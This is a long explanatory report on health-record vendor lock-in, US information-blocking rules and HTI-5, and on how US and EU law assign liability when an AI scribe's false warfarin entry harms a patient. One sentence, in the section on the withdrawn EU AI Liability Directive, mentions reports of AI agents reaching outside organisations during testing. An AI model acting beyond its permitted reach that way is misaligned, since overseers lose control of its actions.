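Vendor lock-in occurs when switching suppliers would cost a customer so much that it stays with one it would otherwise leave. To move from company B's record system to a rival's, the hospital must convert old records, retrain staff and rebuild the connections to its other software. Suppose this costs $20 million and the new system lasts ten years. Ignoring interest, B can charge up to $2 million a year more than an equally good rival before the hospital would save money by leaving. B can charge even more if it makes leaving harder, for example by exporting records in a format that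 only its own software reads well.

A closed interface can also win new customers for a large vendor. If records pass smoothly between B's customers and badly to everyone else, a hospital whose neighbours use B has a reason to choose B too. Openness also attracts buyers, and a careful buyer would insist on it before signing, because buyers have much less bargaining power afterwards. Hospitals also have a reason to withhold data, since patients whose records are hard to move are less likely to go to a competitor.

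Companies usually withhold logs because they fear blame. If company A has a recording in which the patient says "stopped", releasing it could make A lose a customer and perhaps pay compensation. Withholding it isn't reliable evidence of fault if innocent companies also have good reasons to withhold logs, such as trade secrets or other patients' privacy. Without such reasons, economists argue, companies with nothing to hide would release their logs, and everyone would conclude that the one that didn't was at fault. That argument also fails if A never kept a recording, so a company that expects disputes may prefer to record less.

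### Subsidies for systems that exchanged data poorly

In 2009 the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, under which the government paid hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion for adopting electronic records. The share of general hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9 per cent in 2008 to about 84 per cent in 2015. But the first stage of the programme only required a hospital to test once whether its system could send key clinical information to another. The hospital received its money whether or not its neighbours could read its records, and the programme's deadlines left buyers little time to bargain over interfaces.

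Becker's Hospital Review describes a survey of 89 health information exchanges (organisations that pass records between providers), taken before federal rules on information blocking applied. Fifty-five per cent said record vendors blocked information at least some of the time, and 14 per cent said all vendors did. The most common complaint, from 42 per cent, was unreasonably high prices.

Hospitals have since reported less blocking. The table gives figures from ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026). (ONC is the government's health IT office, until recently called ASTP/ONC.)

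| Share of hospitals that perceived possible blocking | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By any organisation | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |
| By care providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| By developers of certified record systems | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Developers' prices | 28% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| Developers' contract terms | 20% | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| Developers' artificial technical barriers | 19% | 19% | 16% | 12% |
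| Developers' refusal to exchange data | 10% | 16% | 11% | 7% |

The last four rows come from separate questions about particular practices. In 2025, 9 per cent of hospitals thought developers might be blocking information, but 22 per cent said developers used price to do so at least sometimes. Many hospitals presumably regard a high fee as ordinary business until a survey lists it as a form of blocking. Complaints about price barely changed after 2023, while complaints about technical barriers and refusals fell. Care providers now attract more suspicion than developers, though providers refuse outright much less often than before.

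Health information exchanges still report far more trouble than hospitals do. In 2019, more than 90 per cent had experienced at least one instance of possible information blocking, compared with 71 per cent in 2025, according to Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*. Most did not think the practice was widespread. An exchange deals with many organisations, so it has more chances to encounter one that blocks information. Both surveys measure perceptions, and whether a practice is really information blocking depends on the facts of each case, according to ONC's *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations’ Experiences*.

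### The rule on information blocking

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made information blocking unlawful, and the detailed rules applied from April 2021. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* defines information blocking to include practices that "materially discourage" access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information. A vendor can therefore break the rule without refusing a request for data, for instance by charging a fee few customers would pay.

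The rule applies to developers of certified health IT, networks and exchanges, and care providers, but it is more lenient on care providers. Arnold & Porter (2025) explain that a developer or exchange is responsible if it knew, or should have known, that its practice was likely to interfere. A care provider is responsible only if it actually knew that the practice was both likely to interfere and unreasonable. Suppose company B and the hospital each adopt a policy that delays records for weeks, without thinking about the effect. B could be in breach because it should have known the effect, while the hospital probably would not be.

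Exceptions protect some practices that would otherwise count as blocking. An organisation can withhold data to prevent harm, protect privacy or keep a system secure, or because a request is infeasible. It can also take a system offline for maintenance, charge fees, license its technology and provide the data in a different way from the one requested. Each exception has conditions. For example, a security measure must address a particular risk and apply to everyone in the same way, so B couldn't cite security to shut out only its competitors. A practice that fits no exception isn't automatically unlawful, because the government must still show that it meets the definition of blocking.

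Developers and exchanges that block information face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the US health department's inspector general. Care providers instead lose Medicare money under a 2024 rule. If the inspector general finds that a hospital blocked information, the hospital can lose three-quarters of that year's increase in its Medicare payment rates.

For years nobody paid either kind of penalty. In their legal alert *The Wait Is Over*, Pitman and Franco (2026) found no enforcement between 2021 and February 2026, despite nearly 1,600 complaints. In September 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the department to put resources into enforcement. In February 2026 the head of ONC, Thomas Keane, announced that it had begun sending letters of nonconformity to developers. According to the Sequoia Project, a non-profit that promotes the exchange of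 health data, these letters aren't penalties. They can lead to a correction plan, the loss of certification or a referral to the inspector general.

The fall in reported blocking therefore began while the penalties were only a threat. The threat may have worked, since losing certification would be disastrous for a record vendor. But interfaces also improved over those years, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

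### What HTI-5 changed

ONC issues its rules on health data under the title *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, or HTI. The first, HTI-1, introduced a requirement to give users 31 facts about a predictive tool. ONC explains that this applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of a certified product. Company B had to provide the facts if it included C's decision-support tool in its record system, but no one had to if the hospital bought the tool directly from C and connected it.

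HTI-5 removes that duty. The government proposed the rule in December 2025 and published the final version on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The proposal would have cut 34 of the 60 certification criteria, by the law firm Reed Smith's count. The final rule cuts 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

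ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic describes the best objection, which is that the main readers were always the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. That seems right, because a list of training data is useful to a buyer comparing two sepsis alerts, even if a doctor with a patient waiting has no use for it. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review, so after the removal the discrimination rule would be the only federal check on them.

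According to Reed Smith, the proposal would also have made clear that "access" and "use" include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems. Company D could then have cited the text if B had locked out its agent. The government put off this change along with the other proposals on information blocking, and the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), does not amend the part of the regulations that deals with blocking. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the delay and said the agency had taken its concerns seriously.

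The existing definitions therefore still apply. They neither mention nor exclude AI agents, so D could argue that a vendor who blocks D's agent is blocking information, though that argument might fail.

The delay also preserves exceptions that the proposal would have narrowed or removed. One of them, listed by Holland & Knight (2026), concerns third parties that want to modify health information, so it matters to any tool that writes to the record. B can refuse under this exception if company A asks to file its notes directly, but not if the hospital, as B's customer, makes the request.

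ONC says in the final rule that it wants future interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions" and hopes developers will combine FHIR with newer standards such as MCP. For now, these are aims and don't require B to give an agent access.

### Two lawsuits over access

The Cures Act does not let a company sue over information blocking, so companies have relied on other laws. Real Time Medical Systems analyses nursing homes' records to find residents whose health is getting worse. Its customers gave it logins to their record system, made by PointClickCare, and Real Time used bots to collect the data. PointClickCare began showing those accounts puzzles meant to tell people from bots. Even people could not read some of them, and failing a puzzle locked the account.

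Real Time sued in Maryland for unfair competition under state law, arguing that the blocking was unfair because it broke the federal rule. PointClickCare replied that the bots slowed its system and threatened its security. In July 2024 a federal judge found that Real Time would probably win and ordered PointClickCare to stop using the illegible puzzles against it. The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the order in March 2025. The order was a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while a case continues, so neither court finally decided whether PointClickCare had blocked information.

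The courts' reasoning is encouraging for a company like D. The nursing homes wanted Real Time to have the data, and the courts did not accept that a vendor could shut out its customers' chosen tool merely because it was automated. Slow systems and weak security are real concerns, but PointClickCare had to show that its response fitted them, and a bot test that no person can solve is hard to defend.

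The second suit relies on antitrust law. Particle Health collects patients' records for other companies through a national exchange network. In 2024 Epic, the largest vendor of hospital records in the United States, stopped answering requests from some of Particle's customers. Epic said these customers had requested records for treatment but wanted them for other purposes. Particle sued in New York that September and alleged that Epic's real aim was to protect its own product, which gives insurers access to records. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some of Particle's claims but allowed the main monopoly claims to continue. At that stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Epic had broken the law.

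Both sides in the Particle case could be partly right. A vendor can sincerely worry about privacy and also profit from acting on that worry. The best evidence of motive is probably whether the vendor applies the same restriction to its own products and partners.

### Contracts that kept software faults quiet

Vendors could also stop customers from talking through contracts for medical record systems, which often treated screenshots and known faults as confidential. Critics call these terms gag clauses. If a hospital found one patient's drugs displayed under another's name, it might have been unable to send a screenshot to other hospitals with the same software. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, warned that such clauses kept people from learning about risks to patients.

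The Cures Act dealt with this through certification. Under rules from 2020, a developer that wants to keep its certificate may not restrict what people say about its business practices, their experience of using its software, or the software's usability, security or ability to exchange data. Developers had to stop enforcing old clauses that imposed such restrictions and remove them when they next amended the contract. The strongest protection is for hazard reports to government agencies and patient safety organisations, which a developer cannot restrict at all.

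A developer can still lawfully protect its source code and other parts that users never see, restrict what its own employees disclose, and forbid people to alter screenshots misleadingly. These rules separate the technology from a customer's account of what went wrong with it, which is a useful distinction for AI tools. HTI-5 revises several certification duties, but it doesn't list the duty not to gag customers among them.

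A company that sells only an uncertified scribe has no such duty. Its contract could forbid the hospital from publishing a comparison of scribes, or from showing another hospital the note in which the scribe changed "stopped warfarin" to "takes warfarin". Ontario's test became public because an auditor general reported it, but a contract might have barred a private hospital from publishing the same results.

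### Who would have to open their files in the warfarin case

In the United States, the information blocking rule would clearly cover only two parties in the warfarin case: the hospital, as a care provider, and company B, if its record system is certified. Companies A, C and D would fall outside the rule if they sold no certified products and ran no health information exchange. Insurers aren't on the rule's list of covered parties, so E would normally be exempt too. In that case, the rule would not bind the company with the recording or the company that refused the treatment.

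The rule also covers only electronic information about a patient that belongs to records used to make decisions about patients. The warfarin entry clearly qualifies. A recording might, if the hospital kept it as part of the patient's record. Company A's prompts, model settings and error logs generally would not, although a log that copies the patient's record contains some protected information. The definition also excludes material prepared for a legal case, so A could commission a frank account of the error for its lawyers and withhold it from the patient without breaking this rule. A court might still order A to disclose some of its records.

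Companies have the same incentives to withhold traces as to withhold health records. Keeping the file to themselves saves them money or helps them avoid blame, while someone else bears the consequences. But a health record is useful to every doctor who treats the patient, so slow access regularly does harm, whereas most traces are useful only after something has gone wrong. Most consultations never lead to a dispute, so requiring every company to send every trace to everyone downstream would create many copies of sensitive data that nobody reads.

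Traces also mix material with very different reasons for secrecy. A file from D's agent might contain the warfarin entry, D's prompt and another patient's details. The patient whose entry it is has a strong claim to see it, but no claim to see the other patient's details. Health records have this problem too, since a note may mention a relative's illness, but clinicians write each record about one person.

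### The vendors' case for limits

Vendors of AI tools can make several fair arguments for restricting access to their systems and records. Full traces could help a rival copy a product, since a large collection of prompts and responses is good training material for a competing model. Extra copies of patient data are a security risk. A heavy user can slow a shared system for everyone, as PointClickCare said of Real Time's bots. Outsiders may also misread a trace, for example by taking a model's explanation of its answer as proof of what caused the answer. If companies expected critics to examine every intermediate step, they might keep fewer logs, which would make faults harder to find.

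These are good reasons to set conditions on access, but much weaker reasons to refuse it entirely. Company D could remove the other patient's details and its own prompt and still show that its agent had read the warfarin entry at 10.14 on Tuesday. E could state which version of its model reviewed the request without explaining how the model works. A2A's opaque execution would not prevent either disclosure.

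A Medicare pilot suggests what the public can learn from disclosure. In the pilot, called WISeR, the government is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states and pays the vendors partly from the savings on care they decline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62 per cent of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not. In the first three months, the government also demanded corrections from four of the six vendors without telling the public. People learned this without any trade secret being revealed. But the disclosure depended on public records law, which would not apply to company E if E worked for a private insurer.

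The figures show that a simple count of reversals can be informative without any of the underlying traces, and that a deployer, here the government, may keep quiet about a tool's faults just as its vendor might. They don't show how many patients the AI would have harmed, since the clinicians caught those cases before a final decision.

### Connectors for one vendor's products

Suppose company B sells its own scribe and links it to B's system with a connector, the software that joins one tool to another. The scribe files notes directly, with their status, dates and a link to the recording. Company A's scribe has no connector, so the doctor has to paste its text into B's system. Pasting is less convenient, and the pasted text loses the record of where it came from, which makes it harder to check. The hospital may then buy B's scribe even if A's is more accurate.

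This closely resembles what happened with health records. The law may help here because the notes contain health information and B is a certified developer, so an unreasonable barrier could be information blocking. But the exception for third parties that modify data would let B refuse a request from A itself, and certified interfaces mainly let other software read records. The hospital would be better placed than A to ask.

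A chain from a single vendor has one advantage for accountability. If B made every tool in the hospital's part of the chain, it would hold all the logs for that part under one set of identifiers and couldn't blame a supplier for the scribe's mistake. The patient or hospital would know whom to ask. But nobody else would have an independent record with which to challenge B's account, and the hospital would find it more expensive to leave if the answer was unsatisfactory. Open connections therefore help competition and outside checking, but they don't by themselves make a fault easier to trace. Tracing one through five companies' tools with open interfaces but no shared identifiers could be harder than tracing it through one company's closed system.

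### Updates that nobody announces

The health record precedent is weakest for changes to a model. A hospital usually knows when its record system gets a new version, because staff have to prepare for it. But a company that runs its AI scribe on its own servers can change the model overnight, so the hospital's earlier tests may no longer apply to the product it uses. A model's version is not health information, so a vendor that keeps it secret isn't legally blocking information. HTI-1 came closer to addressing this, because it required developers to disclose how they would maintain and monitor a predictive tool, but that duty ends on 28 December.

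The hospital can detect some changes without the vendor's help by running the same test consultations through the scribe every week. Suppose an update makes a scribe that previously handled stopped drugs perfectly record 5 per cent of them as current. If the errors are independent, the chance that n test sentences reveal at least one is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Sixty sentences give a 95 per cent chance of finding the problem. If the new fault affected only 0.5 per cent of stopped drugs, 60 sentences would find it 26 per cent of the time, and the hospital would need about 600 for the same 95 per cent chance. A vendor could save the hospital that work by announcing the update. The most likely objection is that a company that changes its prompts several times a day would have to decide which changes deserve a notice, because a hospital notified of every change would soon stop reading the notices.

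## How law and contracts divide responsibility

Suppose going without the drug leaves the patient with a lasting injury and $1 million in losses. Even if an investigator has traced the error to company A's scribe, the patient can recover money only from a party that is legally liable. The patient could bring several kinds of claim, each requiring different proof. The details vary between US states, but the outlines are similar.

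### Negligence and malpractice

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. Each of these must be more likely than not.

One false entry doesn't prove that company A was careless. The patient would need to show what A knew about its scribe's mistakes, how A tested the scribe and what a careful competitor would have done. The European article *Legal challenges for the implementation of advanced clinical digital decision support systems* warns that it will be very hard to determine whether such software meets the professional standard of care. The best evidence is probably A's test results, which A holds. The patient could also sue the hospital for buying the scribe without testing it.

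Company A might argue that the doctor's signature broke the link between its mistake and the injury. Courts usually reject that argument if the later carelessness was foreseeable, and it is very foreseeable that a busy doctor will skim a note. Companies C and E could each argue that the other's tool would have stopped the treatment anyway. In such cases, many courts ask whether each act was a substantial factor in the harm, which resembles Thompson's looser test of cause.

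The patient must also prove what would have happened if the note had been correct. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that E would have approved the drug and a 60 per cent chance that the drug would have prevented the injury. Each is more likely than not, but if they are independent, the chance of both is 42 per cent. A court would reject the claim if it assessed the whole sequence together, but could accept it if it assessed the two facts separately. Some US states instead compensate patients for a lost chance in medical cases, which here would give the patient about $420,000. The combined chance falls with every further tool whose behaviour the patient must reconstruct.

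To prove malpractice, which is negligence by a professional, a patient usually needs another doctor to testify about what a competent doctor would have done. The doctor who signed the note is the easiest defendant to pursue, because the duty to the patient is clear, the signature is on file and doctors normally carry insurance. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) describes work by the legal scholars Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who expect tools that keep a human involved to create more liability for hospitals and clinicians. They also think a poor, opaque tool may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to explain in court, because lawyers will struggle to prove that the opaque tool caused the harm.

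No public malpractice case has involved an AI scribe, according to Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed in September 2026. He added that this "doesn't mean there are zero", and a private settlement would leave little public record.

Company C's warning creates a different risk, because fear of a lawsuit could lead doctors to follow such warnings even when they have good reason to doubt them. If the doctor had overridden the warning and the patient had bled, a log of the ignored warning would have been powerful evidence for the patient's lawyer. Obeying a false warning is much easier to defend. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, by Ridgely and Greenberg, examines the malpractice implications of software that warns of drug interactions.

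### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective when it left the maker's control and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. For design defects, many states also require proof that a safer design was feasible. The patient might argue that the scribe should have asked the doctor to confirm every drug whose status had changed. An expert would need access to the version of the scribe that wrote the note, which company A may have since replaced.

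US courts have often treated software as a service and are reluctant to treat ideas and information as products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to continue to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. A patient could likewise sue over the design of the AI scribe rather than the words "takes warfarin".

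Company C's tool is harder to call defective. It was supposed to warn about drugs that interact with warfarin, and it did. The danger came from connecting it to notes that nobody had checked well enough, and product liability fits a faulty product better than a faulty combination. The patient could argue that C should have expected false entries and shown when somebody last confirmed each drug.

A maker of drugs or medical devices can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is called a learned intermediary. If courts extended this rule to AI scribes, company A could rely on its instruction that doctors check every note, at least against a claim that it failed to warn.

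### Employees and agents

An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. A patient suing a hospital on this basis must prove that the employee was negligent and was doing the job at the time. Many US doctors are contractors, and their patients may have to show that the hospital presented them as its employees.

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under that other's control. Software isn't a legal person, so D's program can't be an agent in this sense, and a court can't find it negligent. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes one possible solution, treating an AI tool as a subordinate whose mistakes count as its supervisor's. It also describes dividing liability by autonomy, with developers liable for tools that work independently and clinicians for tools that assist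 them. Under this division, the scribe would be an assistive tool, so the doctor would be liable for an error by A's software.

Company D can be a legal agent, although its software cannot. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, a recruitment software company, had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen applicants. The patient might similarly argue that D acted as the hospital's agent when it filed the request. Also in 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

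These rules depend on one party controlling another, but some handoffs in a chain may involve no such control. The hospital has some control over D, but neither controls E, so the hospital is unlikely to be liable for E's refusal merely because D's agent asked the question.

### When one party cannot pay

More than one party may be liable for the same injury. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole amount from any one of them, and that party can then seek contributions from the rest.

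Suppose a court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to company A, 30 per cent to the hospital and 10 per cent each to companies C and E. Company A is insolvent and uninsured. The table shows who finally bears the $1 million loss. In the last column, the solvent parties split A's share in proportion to their own fault.

| Party | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several, hospital absorbs A's share | Joint and several, A's share reallocated |
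|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hospital | 30% | $300,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Company C | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Company E | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | – | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Several liability leaves half the loss with the only party that did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability moves that loss to parties that were partly at fault, but the hospital may pay far more than its share because it is the one with money. US states disagree about which is fairer. Some have abolished joint liability for most cases, and others apply it only to defendants above a certain share of the fault. If that threshold were 50 per cent, the hospital in this example would owe $300,000.

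If the faulty tool comes from a small start-up, the company may be unable to pay damages. Joint liability gives the hospital a reason to check A's finances and insurance before buying. Several liability puts the risk of nonpayment on the patient, who never chose the scribe and may not have known which company made it.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces EU rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products on sale by then stay under the old rules. But a product substantially changed by a software update or an AI system's continued learning counts as new, so an AI scribe first sold in 2025 could come under the directive later.

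Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information isn't a product, so company A might argue that the false sentence was only information. The patient could reply that the sentence resulted from a defect in the scribe. The patient's reading seems better, because otherwise the directive would largely not cover software that gives dangerous advice, but courts will have to decide.

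Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone is not enough, so if the patient had paid for the drug after E's refusal and suffered no injury, the directive would not cover the cost.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, which helps the patient argue that C and E should have prepared for false entries. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so an instruction to check the notes would not by itself protect company A.

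#### Who counts as a manufacturer in a chain

A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it integrated or agreed to connect. If company B sold A's scribe as part of its own record system, the patient could claim the full amount from either company. But B doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it, so an open interface doesn't make B liable for every scribe that a hospital connects.

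That protects open systems, but it can leave a chain with no manufacturer responsible for the whole. Company A would still be liable for the scribe as a separate product. If all the tools worked as intended and the harm came from how somebody connected them, the patient might have nobody to sue under the directive. An integrator counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service, but ordinary work connecting tools may not meet that test.

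The directive would usually not cover the hospital or the insurer as users of the tools, unless they had developed or substantially modified one. The patient could still sue them under national law.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The patient must normally prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.

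The directive covers disclosure by the defendant but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sued only company E might therefore have no right under the directive to A's recording. Suing every likely manufacturer would avoid this problem, though it would cost more.

Courts must also presume some facts in the patient's favour, unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the court presumes | When |
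|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required |
| Defect | The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the patient shows that what is missing is likely |

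The last presumption is probably the most useful for AI because the patient doesn't have to explain how a model works or prove why its workings make the case hard. In the warfarin case, the recording would make A's defect fairly easy to show, but it would be harder to show what E's agent would have done with a correct note. Records showing that E usually approved similar requests could make the causal link likely enough for the presumption. E's agent matters even if the patient sues only A, but E's records may then be hard to get.

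#### Defences, shared liability and contracts

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Company A would struggle to prove this, because Ontario's tests had already found scribes recording the wrong drug. Carelessness by the patient could reduce the company's liability, but an error by the doctor who signed the note would not, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes.

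When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. The one that pays can recover from the others under national law. A manufacturer that integrates a small software company's product can agree to waive its right to recover from that company. No contract can limit what a company owes the patient.

The patient generally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The three years therefore don't start while a patient is still reasonably trying to find out which tool failed. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years after if the injury was slow to appear.

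### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, including claims against organisations that use AI. Some papers published in 2026 still cite the proposal, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A patient who wants to sue the hospital or the insurer therefore depends on national rules for proving fault.

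Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. One Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. The AI Act does not solve the patient's problem, because it sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them but gives an injured person no compensation.

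*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to incidents in which AI agents reportedly reached outside organisations during testing. Those incidents are very different from a faulty medical note, and a law written mainly for them might do little for someone who can't prove which of five ordinary tools caused an injury.

### Article 25 of the AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act covers duties along the supply chain. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information. A hospital that bought a general summarising tool could become its provider by using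 it to choose treatments.

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to meet its duties. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that EU parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to allow penalties for breaches.

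If company A built its scribe on another firm's model, and the scribe counted as high-risk, Article 25 would require an agreement between those two firms. The article fits the handoff from A's note to C's tool much less well. C's tool reads whatever is in B's record, and C may have no contract with A. One could argue that the scribe's output is used in C's system, but A hasn't supplied anything to C in the ordinary sense. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, makes the general point that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

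The EU has also delayed the rules on high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, says the rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment, from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they will apply from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

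The delay also affects claims for compensation. A court must presume that a product was defective if a patient shows that it broke mandatory safety rules, such as a requirement to build in logging. A breach of the AI Act's duties can't trigger that presumption until those duties apply.

### Cases and bills in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on who is liable for harm caused by AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question as "wide open" for consumers. In December, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for AI model developers.

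The closest case to E's refusal is a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, in which families of patients alleged that it used an algorithm to cut off care after hospital stays. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue but dismissed others because federal Medicare law displaced them. The families therefore have to show what the insurer promised, which might include a decision by clinical staff, but not that the algorithm was a defective product.

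A patient insured through an employer faces a tighter limit, because ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, usually restricts a claim over a refused benefit to the benefit itself. If the drug cost $2,000, the patient might recover about $2,000 from the insurer for an injury worth $1 million. The patient would then have much more to gain from suing the scribe's maker and the hospital than from suing the insurer, whatever their shares of the blame.

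State law is changing faster. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule removes the excuse that Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat". Other defences remain, so company A could still argue that somebody else's mistake caused the injury.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI tool, if they publish certain information about it. Under the RISE Act, the patient in the warfarin case would probably have to bring a claim against the doctor or hospital.

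Regulators may instead hold whoever instructed an AI agent liable for what it does. Hennis (2026) interprets remarks by the chair of the Federal Trade Commission this way in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. This rule is easy to apply to D's request, because the hospital told D's agent to file it. It doesn't identify who is liable for the false entry, because nobody told the scribe to write that the patient takes warfarin.

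### Errors that an agreed check would have caught

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, includes a rule about errors between computers. The Act treats what a party's software sends as the party's own act, so the hospital couldn't disown D's request merely because no person had read it.

Section 10 covers changes and errors that occur when one party to a transaction sends an electronic record to another. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* contains the same rule. The rule applies if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. That party may avoid the effect of the faulty record if the other would have detected the error by following the procedure.

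Suppose the hospital and the insurer agree that D's agent will attach the patient's pharmacy history to every request, and that E's agent will check it against the list of current drugs. D attaches a history that shows no warfarin since March, but E's agent skips the check and refuses the drug. The hospital did what it agreed to do, and E's agent would have caught the error if it had made the check. The hospital could therefore treat the faulty request as having no effect, which might protect it from a missed deadline or a rule against filing twice.

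If D had forgotten to attach the history, the hospital couldn't use this rule. The outcome would depend on the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract.

It is less certain that the rule covers the scribe's error. Section 10 covers errors such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 and sending the order before noticing, so the fault doesn't have to arise in the network. But company A's scribe made its mistake before D's agent sent anything to E, and a court might decide that D transmitted the record exactly as intended. The rule also does no more than undo the effect of a record. It gives the injured patient no compensation, because the patient was not a party to the exchange.

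A separate part of section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software, if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake. The individual must act promptly and must not have benefited from the transaction. The rule might protect a doctor who mistyped a request on the insurer's website, but it would not cover an error by D's agent because it applies only to mistakes by people.

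The idea behind the rule is useful even where the statute doesn't apply. A party that neglected a check it had agreed to run bears the loss, so nobody has to decide whether its AI model was good enough. The parties need to know only what the check was, who had agreed to run it and whether it would have caught the error.

### Hold-harmless clauses in health software

A hold-harmless clause is a promise not to make another party pay for certain losses. In 2009 the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that such clauses left makers of health software virtually "liability-free". In the article, which Penn Medicine summarises, they said that vendors justified the clauses by treating clinicians as learned intermediaries who could spot and correct the software's mistakes.

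Some of their examples show how weak that justification can be. One program confused pounds with kilograms when calculating a dose from a patient's weight, and a clinician can notice an odd dose. Another program removed warnings about fatal drug allergies, and a clinician may have no way to notice that a warning is missing. A trauma team caught a program that miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls, but if the team had missed it, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm.

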